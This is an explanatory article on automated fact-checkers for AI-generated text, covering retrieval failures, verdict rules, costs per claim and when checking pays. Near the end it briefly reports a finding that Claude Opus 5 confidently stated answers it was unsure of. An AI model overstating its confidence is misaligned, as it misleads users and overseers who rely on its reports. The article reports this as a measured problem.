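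A program then applied the safety rules, which are meant to stop the checker from giving a verdict it can't back up. One rule requires at least one passage that the judge has marked as supporting before a "supported" verdict can stand. There was none, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". The rule correctly detected a problem, but it could only withdraw the verdict. If the program had taken the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages, it would have been right in this case and in the four others like it.

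In 10 of the 18 cases, the judge's verdict was correct before a rule removed it. One rule removed seven of these verdicts. It searches for words such as "said" or "declared", then has the model check whether the evidence establishes who said what, and when. The rule sometimes fired on claims that didn't report anyone's words. For example, in a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", the program treated "states" as a verb.

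Over all 293 claims, the rules removed ten correct verdicts and corrected five wrong ones. The net loss was on AVeriTeC, where the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. Calling every AVeriTeC claim in the sample contradicted would have scored 66%. The problem was a badly chosen list of trigger words, which is easy to repair, but judging from overall accuracy alone, the judge seemed too cautious.

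Another common precaution is to accept a verdict only if two models agree. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tried this on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims and recorded "not enough information" whenever the models disagreed. The rule lowered the scores of all three language models they tested. The macro-F1 of the best, Qwen3 8B, which is its F1 score averaged over the three labels, fell from 0.794 to 0.739. The second model, which read the evidence one sentence at a time, was much weaker and scored only 0.316 on its own, so its disagreement was poor evidence that the first model was wrong. A stronger second model might have given a different result.

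### What counts as enough

The 15 cases in which the judge did not decide are harder to call errors. In one, the claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, and the annotators had labeled it contradicted. The evidence described the film as science fiction, and the judge did not conclude from this that it wasn't horror. A film can be both, just as Shakira could be both Colombian and Canadian, so leaving the claim undecided seems defensible by the reasoning of FEVER's own guidelines.

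Four AVeriTeC claims came from satirical or fabricated news. The annotators treated that origin as enough to reject them, whereas the judge objected that the passages did not address the event itself. In another case, the judge failed to do the division needed to check a percentage. Claude, Anthropic's model, proposed the classification behind these descriptions, and no one independently validated it, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

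A larger judge may not help. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the same passages for each claim. Depending on the model, between 17 and 82 of the 215 supported or contradicted claims ended as "not enough information". The smallest model had the fewest, and the largest had 28. Eight of the ten sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own marks on the passages. This comparison is less clear than the main one because no one checked whether the passages contained the complete evidence, so some of the "not enough information" verdicts may have been right. All ten models can also run on local hardware, and the strongest current models might do much better.

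### When the evidence is hard to find

Accuracy fell when the checker had to search the full collections instead of the small stores. With a single search, it fell by 19.0 percentage points on FEVER, 17.2 on FEVER 2.0 and 29.0 on AVeriTeC. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the small stores and then for the full collections.

| Strategy | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim, full collections |
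|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0 → 62.0 | 74.2 → 57.0 | 65.0 → 36.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81.0 → 65.0 | 68.8 → 55.9 | 65.0 → 34.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger | 81.0 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Agent | 80.0 → 66.0 | 66.7 → 51.6 | 65.0 → 42.0 | 7.7–10.9 |

This time there was more evidence for a second search to find, but no strategy recovered more than a few points of the loss. The gate and the ledger completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each set. The agent searched the most, but its final passages contained complete evidence for fewer claims than a single search's passages did. It did somewhat better on FEVER and AVeriTeC and worse on FEVER 2.0. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, it scored 54.2% using almost nine model calls per claim, compared with 55.7% for a single search.

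The next table shows what happened to the evidence when a single search led to a wrong verdict. It covers only claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence.

| What happened to the evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the judge did not receive all of it | 2 | 3 |
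| The judge received all of it | 56 | 20 |
| The checker failed to finish | 4 | 2 |

All 37 errors in the first row are on AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked at least one page the annotators had cited. No search could have found those pages, although another page might have served as well. The AVeriTeC figures are also harder to interpret because the form of the evidence changed. The judge read answers that annotators had written with the verdict in mind when it used the small stores, but ordinary web text when it used the full collections. For the full collections, Pavlíček and colleagues counted the evidence as complete if the judge had a passage from every cited page, even if it was the wrong passage.

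For the Wikipedia claims, this table lists 27 errors in each condition. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from claims that the annotators had labeled "not enough information". The checker got 49 of these 65 right with the small stores and only 14 with the full Wikipedia. Most of the apparent success with the small stores was easy, because they held nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims. Wikipedia does have pages on those subjects, and when the judge was given related passages, it usually decided that they supported or contradicted the claim. So although the model had been too reluctant to decide when the evidence was complete, it often seems to have decided too readily when the evidence was partial. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of these verdicts were justified.

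### How far to trust these numbers

Some of the differences between strategies are probably noise. Pavlíček and colleagues used settings that are supposed to make a model's replies repeatable. But when they reran the single search and sent the judge identical requests, 20 of 293 verdicts changed in the small stores and 32 of 292 in the full collections. The changes mostly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by about a point in the small stores and by two to five in the full collections. Still, roughly one in ten verdicts may flip on a second try, which matters to a reader who relies on a single verdict. Some other repeat runs gave identical replies. The cause of the changes is unclear, but it may have to do with how the server stores earlier requests.

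This variation was smaller in a later run, in which the server didn't have to keep reloading the model. There the gate scored one to four points higher than a single search but made more than twice as many calls. A second search may therefore help modestly, but with about a hundred claims in each set, the tests could detect only net differences of roughly eight to twelve claims or more.

The developers had also used the 293 claims while building the checker, which may have affected both its accuracy and the comparison between strategies. The 714 further claims were new, but were used to test only the single search and the agent. All the search strategies relied on the same small model to plan their searches. A stronger model might generate better questions, which gave AVeriTeC's human annotators such an advantage. The results are a good reason to measure whether more searches help before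 adding them, but they don't show that repeated searching is useless.

### Finding a page is not the same as reading it

Many checkers, including VeriScore, judge claims from search-result snippets without opening the pages. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *FaStfact* that these snippets averaged 24 words, compared with 7,054 for the full pages. In one of their examples, VeriScore checked the claim "The global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015." Its snippets contained growth figures for the wrong periods, so its verdict was "not enough evidence".

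FaStfact, their own checker, downloads the full pages and selects the parts most relevant to the claim. For this claim it found a table showing that sales rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015, and it correctly judged the claim contradicted. But it gave a bad reason, which was that growth varied from year to year, between 14% and 59%. By that reasoning it would also have rejected the correct average, about 37% a year. Using the full page fixed the search, but the judgement was still flawed, even though the verdict was right. Wan and colleagues report that FaStfact's overall scores were closer to human ones than VeriScore's, but it also extracts claims differently, so the improvement can't be credited to the longer evidence alone.

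Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested this more directly in *Retrieved but Not Read*, using facts that had changed after the models' training. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over in March, but the model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed that Chriss was CEO, citing an old article on PayPal's site.

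Across seven model set-ups given the same search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, and 1.3% when it had opened a page and cited it. The difference could partly reflect which questions led models to open pages, but Walters and colleagues also tested 50 claims about sports with the right Wikipedia page already in the prompt. Gemma-4-31b, a Google model, endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when it was given the page. Qwen3-8b still did so 8 times, down from 16, so a weak model can stick to what it learned in training even when the current page is in its prompt.

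Models can stop reading too early even with a link to the right document. *PaperAsk* (2025) tested chatbots on checking claims against scientific papers. When given a link to the paper, the chatbots tended to read the abstract first and go on to the full text only if the abstract seemed insufficient. They failed on 12–18% of claim checks, compared with 1–3% when given the full text directly.

### Too much text, in the wrong place

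Giving the judge everything also has a drawback. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to label claims as supported or contradicted. They gave the models the correct evidence for each claim but surrounded it with irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and moved the evidence through the text in eleven steps.

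Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the very beginning or end of the text, and it tended to fall as the text grew longer. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82% when given only the evidence. With the evidence in the middle of 16,000 tokens, it scored 52%, which is lower than the 62% it scored with no evidence. The newer and larger Qwen3-32B was much steadier, scoring between 76% and 83% on the same claims at every length with the evidence in the middle.

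Length alone does not explain the results, since both Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. An article about llamas is also an odd substitute for search results because it is easy to recognize as irrelevant. Real results often concern the right subject without settling the claim, and in the Wikipedia tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, such passages seem to have led the judge to unwarranted verdicts.

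The order of passages may affect accuracy even in short prompts. Pavlíček and colleagues searched the small AVeriTeC stores with and without a program that sorts passages by relevance. The judge almost always received the same passages either way, but their order differed for 31 of 100 claims. Accuracy was 65% with sorting and 61% without, though repeated runs varied enough that this difference could be chance.

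### What each kind of error calls for

With fairly little effort, developers can find where their own checker fails. They need a sample of claims with known evidence, a record of the passages the judge received, and the judge's verdicts before and after any safety rule is applied.

If the evidence isn't in the collection, searching it again won't help, and the checker needs other sources. If the evidence is there but the search missed it, more searching can help, though the choice of query may matter more than the number of searches, as AVeriTeC's results of nine and 16 out of 20 suggest. If the search found the right page but the judge saw only a snippet, the checker should open the page, select the few relevant passages and put the best one first.

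When the judge has the complete evidence and still gets the claim wrong, a stronger model may help, or a calculator if the claim depends on arithmetic. If the judge leaves the claim undecided, the developers should first settle what they want it to infer. For example, the instructions could state whether coming from a satirical site is enough to reject a story. When the judge's verdict contradicts its own marks on the passages, the program can run the judge again or take the verdict from the marks. Across the ten models that Pavlíček and colleagues compared, using the marks would have given the right label in 19 of 27 such cases, without another search.

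## What does it cost to check every claim?

Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies for the first FActScore results. This cost about $4 per biography, so human checking of the 6,500 biographies in their later comparison of models would have cost $26,000. At those wages, $4 pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work. The biographies contained about 34 facts on average, so the freelancers spent less than half a minute on each fact.

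### Was SAFE better than people?

SAFE replaced the freelancers with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, about a twentieth of the human price, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Its verdicts matched the freelancers' on 72% of the 16,011 facts that Wei and colleagues compared. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 cases, the freelancers were right in 19, and both were wrong in five.

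If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on at least 7% of all the facts and the freelancers on at least 23%. The true rates are probably higher, because some of the verdicts they agreed on must also have been wrong.

Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman", and VentureBeat used the word in its headline, *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, objected the same week. In a post reproduced in ForkLog's *DeepMind Unveils AI Model for Fact-Checking* (2024), he wrote that "superhuman" seemed to mean better than "an underpaid crowd worker", and compared this to calling a 1985 chess program superhuman.

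Marcus had a point, since professional fact-checkers don't work at half a minute per fact. The freelancers were also limited to Wikipedia, so they had to reject true facts it didn't mention, while SAFE could find those facts elsewhere on the web. This may explain many of the freelancers' errors. When two of them checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, which suggests that they shared a limitation and were not simply careless. SAFE could replace this kind of annotation at a much lower price, but no one had compared it with expert fact-checkers.

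### Where the money and time go

*VeriFastScore* counts the steps in a VeriScore check. An average answer has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the claims. These 60 or so calls take about 100 seconds, and the searches account for a fifth of that. Running the calls in parallel, as Chen and colleagues did, shortens the wait but costs about the same because the number of calls doesn't change.

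VeriScore saves money by reading only snippets. The cost of reading whole pages depends mainly on the model. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* lists web searches at one cent each, plus the cost of the tokens the model reads. A page of about 7,000 words, the average Wan and colleagues found, comes to more than 9,000 tokens. Reading it costs about 0.2 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is less than the search, and about 9 cents with GPT-6 Astra.

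The last cost is human review, because someone has to decide what to do about the claims that the checker flags.

### One call instead of sixty

VeriFastScore avoids most of these calls. It uses each sentence of the answer as a search query and puts the snippets from all the searches, about 4,000 tokens, into a single prompt with the answer. A small Llama model trained on VeriScore's output then lists and labels all the claims at once.

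The paper reports that this is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, but its average times of 104 and 23 seconds imply a factor of 4.5. Payments to outside services fell by 39%, as expected from running 14 searches instead of 23.

The shortcut loses a good deal of accuracy, at least when measured against VeriScore's verdicts. Of the claims VeriScore found, VeriFastScore gave the same label to 66%, gave the opposite label to 17.6%, and missed another 15%. Some of these differences are probably VeriScore's mistakes. For example, VeriScore extracted the claim that "navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" from an answer about the dangers of rainforests, while VeriFastScore correctly attributed the rainstorms to the unpredictable weather.

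Many of the differences cancel out in the totals. The two systems' scores correlated at 0.80 for single answers and at 0.94 when averaged for each of 12 models. VeriFastScore is therefore better suited to ranking models than to screening single claims.

### Experts on hard text

A checker can verify or refute most of the facts in a biography using a single web page. In *DeepFact*, published in March, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on much harder material, the long reviews of scientific literature that an AI agent writes after many searches, known as deep research reports. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single difficult claim can take a person hours to check.

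To find out which claims were right, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, then chose the three of the resulting reports they felt most confident checking. This produced fifteen reports, so there were probably only five students.

Huang and colleagues hid 143 test claims with known answers among the claims to be checked. They made 120 of these by introducing a mistake into a sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims that they had confirmed in the cited source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

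Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, so they must have accepted many of the planted mistakes. The result shows that specialists easily overlook errors in this kind of text, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary claims, most of which are supported.

Three rounds of auditing followed, each with a stronger AI agent. The agent checked the same claims, and when it disagreed with the current verdict, the students compared the arguments and chose the better one. They didn't know how reliable the agents were. The students' accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

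When a student and the agent disagreed, the student usually settled on the correct verdict. In the first round of auditing, only the agent was right on 28% of the test claims, and the students accepted four fifths of these corrections. On another 16%, only the student was right, and the students kept their own verdict about as often. But they corrected none of the mistakes that the agent had also made.

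The full benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 expert hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. The students earned about $30 an hour on average, so each claim would cost around $13. On the 15 reports, the first round, without agents, took 65.5% of the experts' time. The three rounds of auditing took the rest, so raising accuracy by 30 points took about half as much time as the original verdicts.

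### Cheap checkers on hard text

Huang and colleagues then tested several checkers on the 621 claims from the 15 reports, including the hidden ones. The checkers in the table all used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own agent.

| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | negligible |
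| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | 77.9% | 88.2% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

SAFE and VeriScore scored lower than the roughly 59% that a checker would have gotten by labeling every claim "supported". They rejected most of the supported claims, largely because the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a paper and seldom appears in a search snippet. The scoring also put them at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues counted a whole sentence as unsupported if any fact extracted from it failed.

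GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted for checking, had the opposite fault. It accepted almost every supported claim but also most of the unsupported ones, apparently because it treated sources on the same topic as support. A larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy.

DeepFact-Eval reads much more closely. It first reads the whole report to understand the claim in context, then writes up to five search queries. A cheaper model summarizes the documents these return. The agent then uses follow-up questions to look in each document for details the summary left out, such as the conditions under which a result holds. If the evidence still seems insufficient, it can repeat the process once. Checking one claim this way takes about 517,000 input tokens and 19,000 output tokens, so nearly all the cost comes from reading.

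The benchmark probably favors DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because versions of DeepFact-Eval served as the agent in the last two rounds of auditing and proposed some of the labels that the students accepted as correct. Tests on older datasets help check for this bias. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82% of those in Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers. They matched only 55% in a sample from ExpertQA, which contains experts' judgements of chatbot answers. But when other experts re-examined 30 of the ExpertQA disagreements without seeing either verdict, they sided with DeepFact-Eval in 28.

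### The bill for a 300-claim report

At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost $348 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten would cost $63, because the agent can use the same documents for several claims. If the accuracy figures held for this report, the agent would get about 50 verdicts wrong checking claims one at a time and 71 checking them in groups. The more expensive method would get 21 more verdicts right for an extra $285, or about $13 each, which is close to the cost of having an expert examine a claim.

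These figures use OpenAI's December 2025 prices for GPT-4.1. That model's price had not changed by September 2026, but some newer models are much cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July. The next table estimates the cost of the same report at the September prices, assuming each model uses as many tokens as GPT-4.1 did.

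| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One claim at a time | Ten claims at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $2.00 / $8.00 | $348 | $63 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10.00 | $250 | $46 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $38 | $7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 / $50.00 | $1,830 | $333 |

The assumption about tokens favors the newer models. Axios notes that reasoning models use far more tokens on long tasks, so the real bills could be considerably higher. Accuracy also depends on the model. DeepFact-Eval scored 87.2% with GPT-5 but only 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Luna came out after this study, and it didn't open a single page when asked about PayPal's CEO, which is a reason to test it before relying on its low price.

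The estimates also leave out search fees. DeepFact-Eval runs up to ten searches per claim. At one cent each, these would add as much as $30 to the bill for checking claims one at a time. That is a small addition when the models cost $348, but it would nearly double the bill with Luna. As models get cheaper, search fees will make up more of the total unless they fall too.

Human review can cost more than any of this. Apart from the planted mistakes, 27% of the benchmark's claims were unsupported. At that rate, DeepFact-Eval would flag about 90 of the 300 claims, and nearly a third of the flags would be false alarms. Judging by the time experts spent on the first round of auditing, settling a disputed claim takes about nine minutes when the reviewer has the agent's argument to read. Reviewing all the flags would then take around 14 hours and cost about $400. A typical report might need less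 review, because Huang and colleagues chose benchmark claims that were important or likely to be wrong. A cheaper model would do little to reduce the cost of review, and a less accurate one could increase it by raising more false alarms.

### When the source is already known

Checking costs much less when the text names its source. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that checks whether a cited paper says what a scientific article attributes to it. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, first rewrites the citing sentence to keep only the part that the citation is meant to support. It then picks out up to ten relevant sentences from the full text of the cited paper. A classifier then labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error.

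For each citation, rewriting the sentence costs about 0.1 cents, finding the evidence costs 1 cent, and the classifier adds at most 0.12 cents. Checking 10,000 citations would cost between $110 and $122. Finding the evidence makes up more than 80% of the total because the model has to read a whole paper for each citation. The estimate doesn't include the money the system could save by reading a paper once for all the citations to it.

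The system costs about a hundredth as much per claim as DeepFact-Eval, but it can only show that a paper contains a finding. It doesn't search for other papers that contradict the finding. Its verdicts are also unreliable, with the best automatic versions reaching a macro-F1 of 0.69 on 144 test citations.

Spending money on finding evidence seems worthwhile. A conventional keyword search using the original sentence found 38% of the evidence that human annotators had marked, while GPT-5-mini using the rewritten sentence found 64%. With the better evidence, the average F1 score of nine small classifiers rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Two intermediate methods found 45% and 50% of the evidence but didn't make the classifiers detectably more accurate, so a modest improvement in search may bring no benefit.

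Spending more on the final judgement helped less. GPT-5-nano classified as well as GPT-5-mini at about a third of the price, and some larger models did much worse than either. For publishers with very large numbers of citations, He and colleagues suggest checking only the most important ones.

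## Which claims are worth checking?

A publisher that can't check everything might start with the most important claims, but importance is only half of the matter. A minor claim that is probably wrong can be a better use of a search than a major one that is almost certainly right. A simple rule weighs both against the costs. Checking a claim pays when

B × D × H > (1 − B) × F × A + C

- B is the base rate, the chance that a claim of this kind is false before anyone checks it.
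- D is the detection rate, the share of false claims that the checker flags.
- H is the harm avoided by catching a false claim, minus the work of confirming and correcting the error.
- F is the false-alarm rate, the share of true claims that the checker wrongly flags.
- A is the cost of one false alarm, such as a reviewer's time or the loss of a true statement that a program deletes.
- C is the price of the check itself, in searches and model calls.

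A claim is worth checking if the harm that a check prevents on average is greater than the check's average cost. This can differ from one sentence to the next. A chatbot may be equally likely to get a drug's dose and its launch year wrong, but only the wrong dose could hurt someone.

### The same checker at different base rates

This example again uses a checker that catches 90% of false claims (D = 0.9) and wrongly flags 10% of true ones (F = 0.1). A check costs 20 cents, about what DeepFact-Eval costs when it checks ten claims at a time. A false alarm costs $4.50, the cost of nine minutes of an expert's time at $30 an hour. The last column of the table shows how much harm an average error must do for checking to be worth its cost.

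| Base rate | False claims caught, per 1,000 checked | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Harm at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | $2 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | $7 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | $14 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | $72 |

The checker is equally good in every row, but at a base rate of 1%, a reviewer has to read about 12 flags to find one real error, and may stop taking the flags seriously well before then.

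False alarms account for most of the cost in the bottom row. Making the check free would lower the harm at which checking breaks even only from $72 to about $50. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would lower it to $27, even with the check at full price. For text that is already accurate, a checker that rarely rejects true claims is therefore more valuable than one with a low price.

Published test results can hide this problem, because researchers often raise the share of false claims in a test so that it measures both kinds of error. In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) tested a checker on BingCheck, a set of labeled claims that includes 3,581 true ones and 42 false ones. They kept all the false claims but only 100 of the true ones. Using the small model GPT-4o-mini, their checker caught 67% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 9% of the true ones, so 74% of the claims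 it flagged were false. With the same error rates on the full set, it would have flagged about 350 claims, of which only 28 (8%) would have been false. They also left out claims that the annotators marked "not supported", so the original answers probably had more faults than these counts suggest.

A screening system also needs a rule for claims that the checker can't settle. If the system flags them, the true ones count as false alarms, and F can be far above 10%. On the research reports that Huang and colleagues collected, VeriScore's false-alarm rate was 63%.

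### Measured error rates

The base rate depends on the model and even more on what people ask it. The table shows results for two versions of GPT-5, released in August 2025. The version called gpt-5-thinking reasons before it answers, and gpt-5-main answers faster.

| Prompts | Model | Claims judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, with web search | gpt-5-thinking | 0.7–0.8% |
| LongFact, without search | gpt-5-thinking | 1.1–1.4% |
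| Biographies, with web search | gpt-5-thinking | 1.0% |
| Biographies, without search | gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT conversations, with web search | gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT conversations, with web search | gpt-5-main | 9.6% |

LongFact is a set of questions, written by a language model, that ask for detailed answers about well-documented concepts, people and places. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the older model o3 listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the question. It then searched the web to check them in batches of ten, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. It graded the biographies the same way.

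These low rates also mean that o3, the grader, rarely rejected true claims. If it had wrongly rejected 10% of them, it would have reported an error rate of about 10% or more. Its false-alarm rate on LongFact must therefore have been around 1% at most. When the facts are easy to find, a checker can do much better than the one in the example above. The figures don't show how many errors o3 missed.

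OpenAI used a grading model with web access to check claims in the ChatGPT conversations, and had people judge some of the same claims. The people agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff looked into the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify real errors that the people had missed. That supports using the grader, but because the people and the grader disagreed on a quarter of the claims, the difference between error rates of 4% and 6% may not mean much.

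Harder questions produce many more errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), at Meta, wrote a set of difficult questions and had people grade the answers of six leading models. About 40% of the claims were not factual, compared with about 10% on existing test sets. The type of claim matters too. In a *Nature* report, reprinted by Human Progress as *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a researcher says that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access. Someone with a small budget for checking GPT-5's offline answers should check the citations first.

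Later figures are hard to compare with these. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The same comparison gives 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, but OpenAI's August 2025 chart gave 4.5% and 4.8% for that model. The prompts or the grading had probably changed, because the same model's rate of incorrect claims had apparently fallen by three quarters while its rate of responses with major errors had risen by half.

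In 2026 OpenAI's published results have been more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they make false claims. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance. That could be a fall from roughly 20% to 10% or from 1% to 0.5%, which would lead to very different decisions about checking.

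The user-flagged conversations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) don't give a base rate either, because, according to the card, error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. The card's section on hallucinations also doesn't describe the grader. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), complained that the card does not always explain its tests properly, and cited the internal hallucination benchmark as one example.

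Anyone deciding whether to check a model's output should measure the error rate on their own material. This takes more work as models improve and errors become rarer. A person who checks 300 random claims and finds no errors can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

The base rate of errors also varies within a single text, so it can help to check only the claims most likely to be false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and that a model is highly confident in 700 of the claims, including 7 of the false ones. The other 300 claims then include 43 false ones. With the 90% checker from the earlier example, checking everything catches 45 errors and raises 95 false alarms. Checking only the 300 doubtful claims requires 70% fewer checks and raises only 26 false alarms, but it catches 39 errors, six fewer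 than checking everything.

FIRE, the 2024 checker by Xie and colleagues, applies this idea one claim at a time. A language model first receives the claim with no evidence. If it is confident, it gives a verdict. Otherwise it writes a search query, and the program adds the results to the evidence and prompts the model again. This continues until the model is confident or reaches a limit on searches, at which point it must give a verdict. The program also stops early if the model writes nearly the same query twice in a row.

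With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE checked 559 claims in an hour and a quarter for $0.34, while SAFE took more than four hours and cost $3.36. At about a tenth of a cent per search, these costs imply that SAFE ran five searches per claim and FIRE ran one for every three claims. Xie and colleagues report that FIRE cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5, averaged over several rival systems. Compared with SAFE alone, the factors are about 3 and 15.

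They conclude that FIRE performs slightly better than its rivals, but the results with GPT-4o-mini are mixed. The next table covers two of the three test sets, FacTool-QA and BingCheck. Its last column shows FIRE's results without access to search.

| | SAFE | FIRE | FIRE without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA: false claims caught | 79% | 59% | 48% |
| FacTool-QA: true claims wrongly flagged | 18% | 12% | 16% |
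| BingCheck: false claims caught | 69% | 67% | 57% |
| BingCheck: true claims wrongly flagged | 19% | 9% | 10% |

On BingCheck, FIRE was cheaper and also performed better. On FacTool-QA, it missed about 11 more of the 56 false claims than SAFE did, but wrongly flagged about 11 fewer of the 177 true ones. That tradeoff is good only if a missed error does no more harm than a false alarm, which is seldom the case in medicine or law.

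Xie and colleagues also tried making FIRE search at least once for every claim. On a development set of 631 claims, this nearly doubled the search cost and left the F1 score for false claims at 0.67, so they dropped the requirement. By their figures, the extra searches cost 41 cents, caught about six more false claims and wrongly flagged about 14 more true ones. They would be worth running for someone who considers a missed error three times as bad as a false alarm.

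The wording of FIRE's instructions also affected how often it searched. When GPT-4o-mini could write out its reasoning, it judged most BingCheck claims without searching. When Xie and colleagues told it not to write out its reasoning, it searched at least once for most claims, and its verdicts were somewhat less accurate. A developer who changes the prompt may therefore unintentionally change both the cost and the error rate.

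FaStFact, the checker by Wan and colleagues that reads full web pages, decides which claims need a search as it extracts them. The model that extracts each claim also labels it supported, non-supported, irrelevant, likely supported, likely non-supported or unsure. FaStFact skips the search only if the label is one of the first three and the model gave that label a probability above a set threshold. The threshold is there because a model may otherwise mark nearly everything as true.

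FaStFact used an average of 5,615 tokens per answer, compared with 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE. Part of this reduction comes from extracting claims from several sentences at once. Wan and colleagues report that FaStFact gave the answers they tested an average score of 0.780, close to the 0.792 that human annotators gave. The averages are close partly by chance, because FaStFact scored biographies much too high (0.677 against 0.522) and another of the five sets much too low (0.774 against 0.889). Its individual verdicts matched the annotators' labels exactly for 85% of claims overall and 69% of those in biographies.

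### Errors stated with confidence

All these methods skip a false claim if the model is confident it is true. FIRE's lower detection rate on FacTool-QA is probably due in part to such claims. Xie and colleagues examined 135 of FIRE's failures and traced 16 to falsehoods the model had learned in training. Another 30 came from missing, insufficient or inaccurate evidence, including cases where the model reasoned its way to the wrong verdict without searching.

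*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a test of a similar method on 63 real-world claims from AVeriTeC and 55 claims about climate science. The model could either return a verdict in the first round or trigger a second, larger search. It triggered one for 16 of the AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the climate claims.

On AVeriTeC, accuracy was 47.6%, up from 38.1% with a single search. On the climate claims, it fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, a difference of two claims. When the model received evidence that people had selected, it scored 87.3% on AVeriTeC and 70.9% on the climate claims, so most of its AVeriTeC errors seem to have come from poor evidence. Yet the model often gave a verdict on poor evidence instead of searching again. It got 33 AVeriTeC claims wrong but ran a second search for only 16, so at least 17 of the 47 claims it settled in the first round were wrong.

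Newer models can also sound surer than they are. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A system that relies on the model's wording would skip such claims, though one that uses the probabilities behind the words, as FaStFact does, might still check them. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A threshold for choosing which claims to check may therefore suit one model but not its successor.

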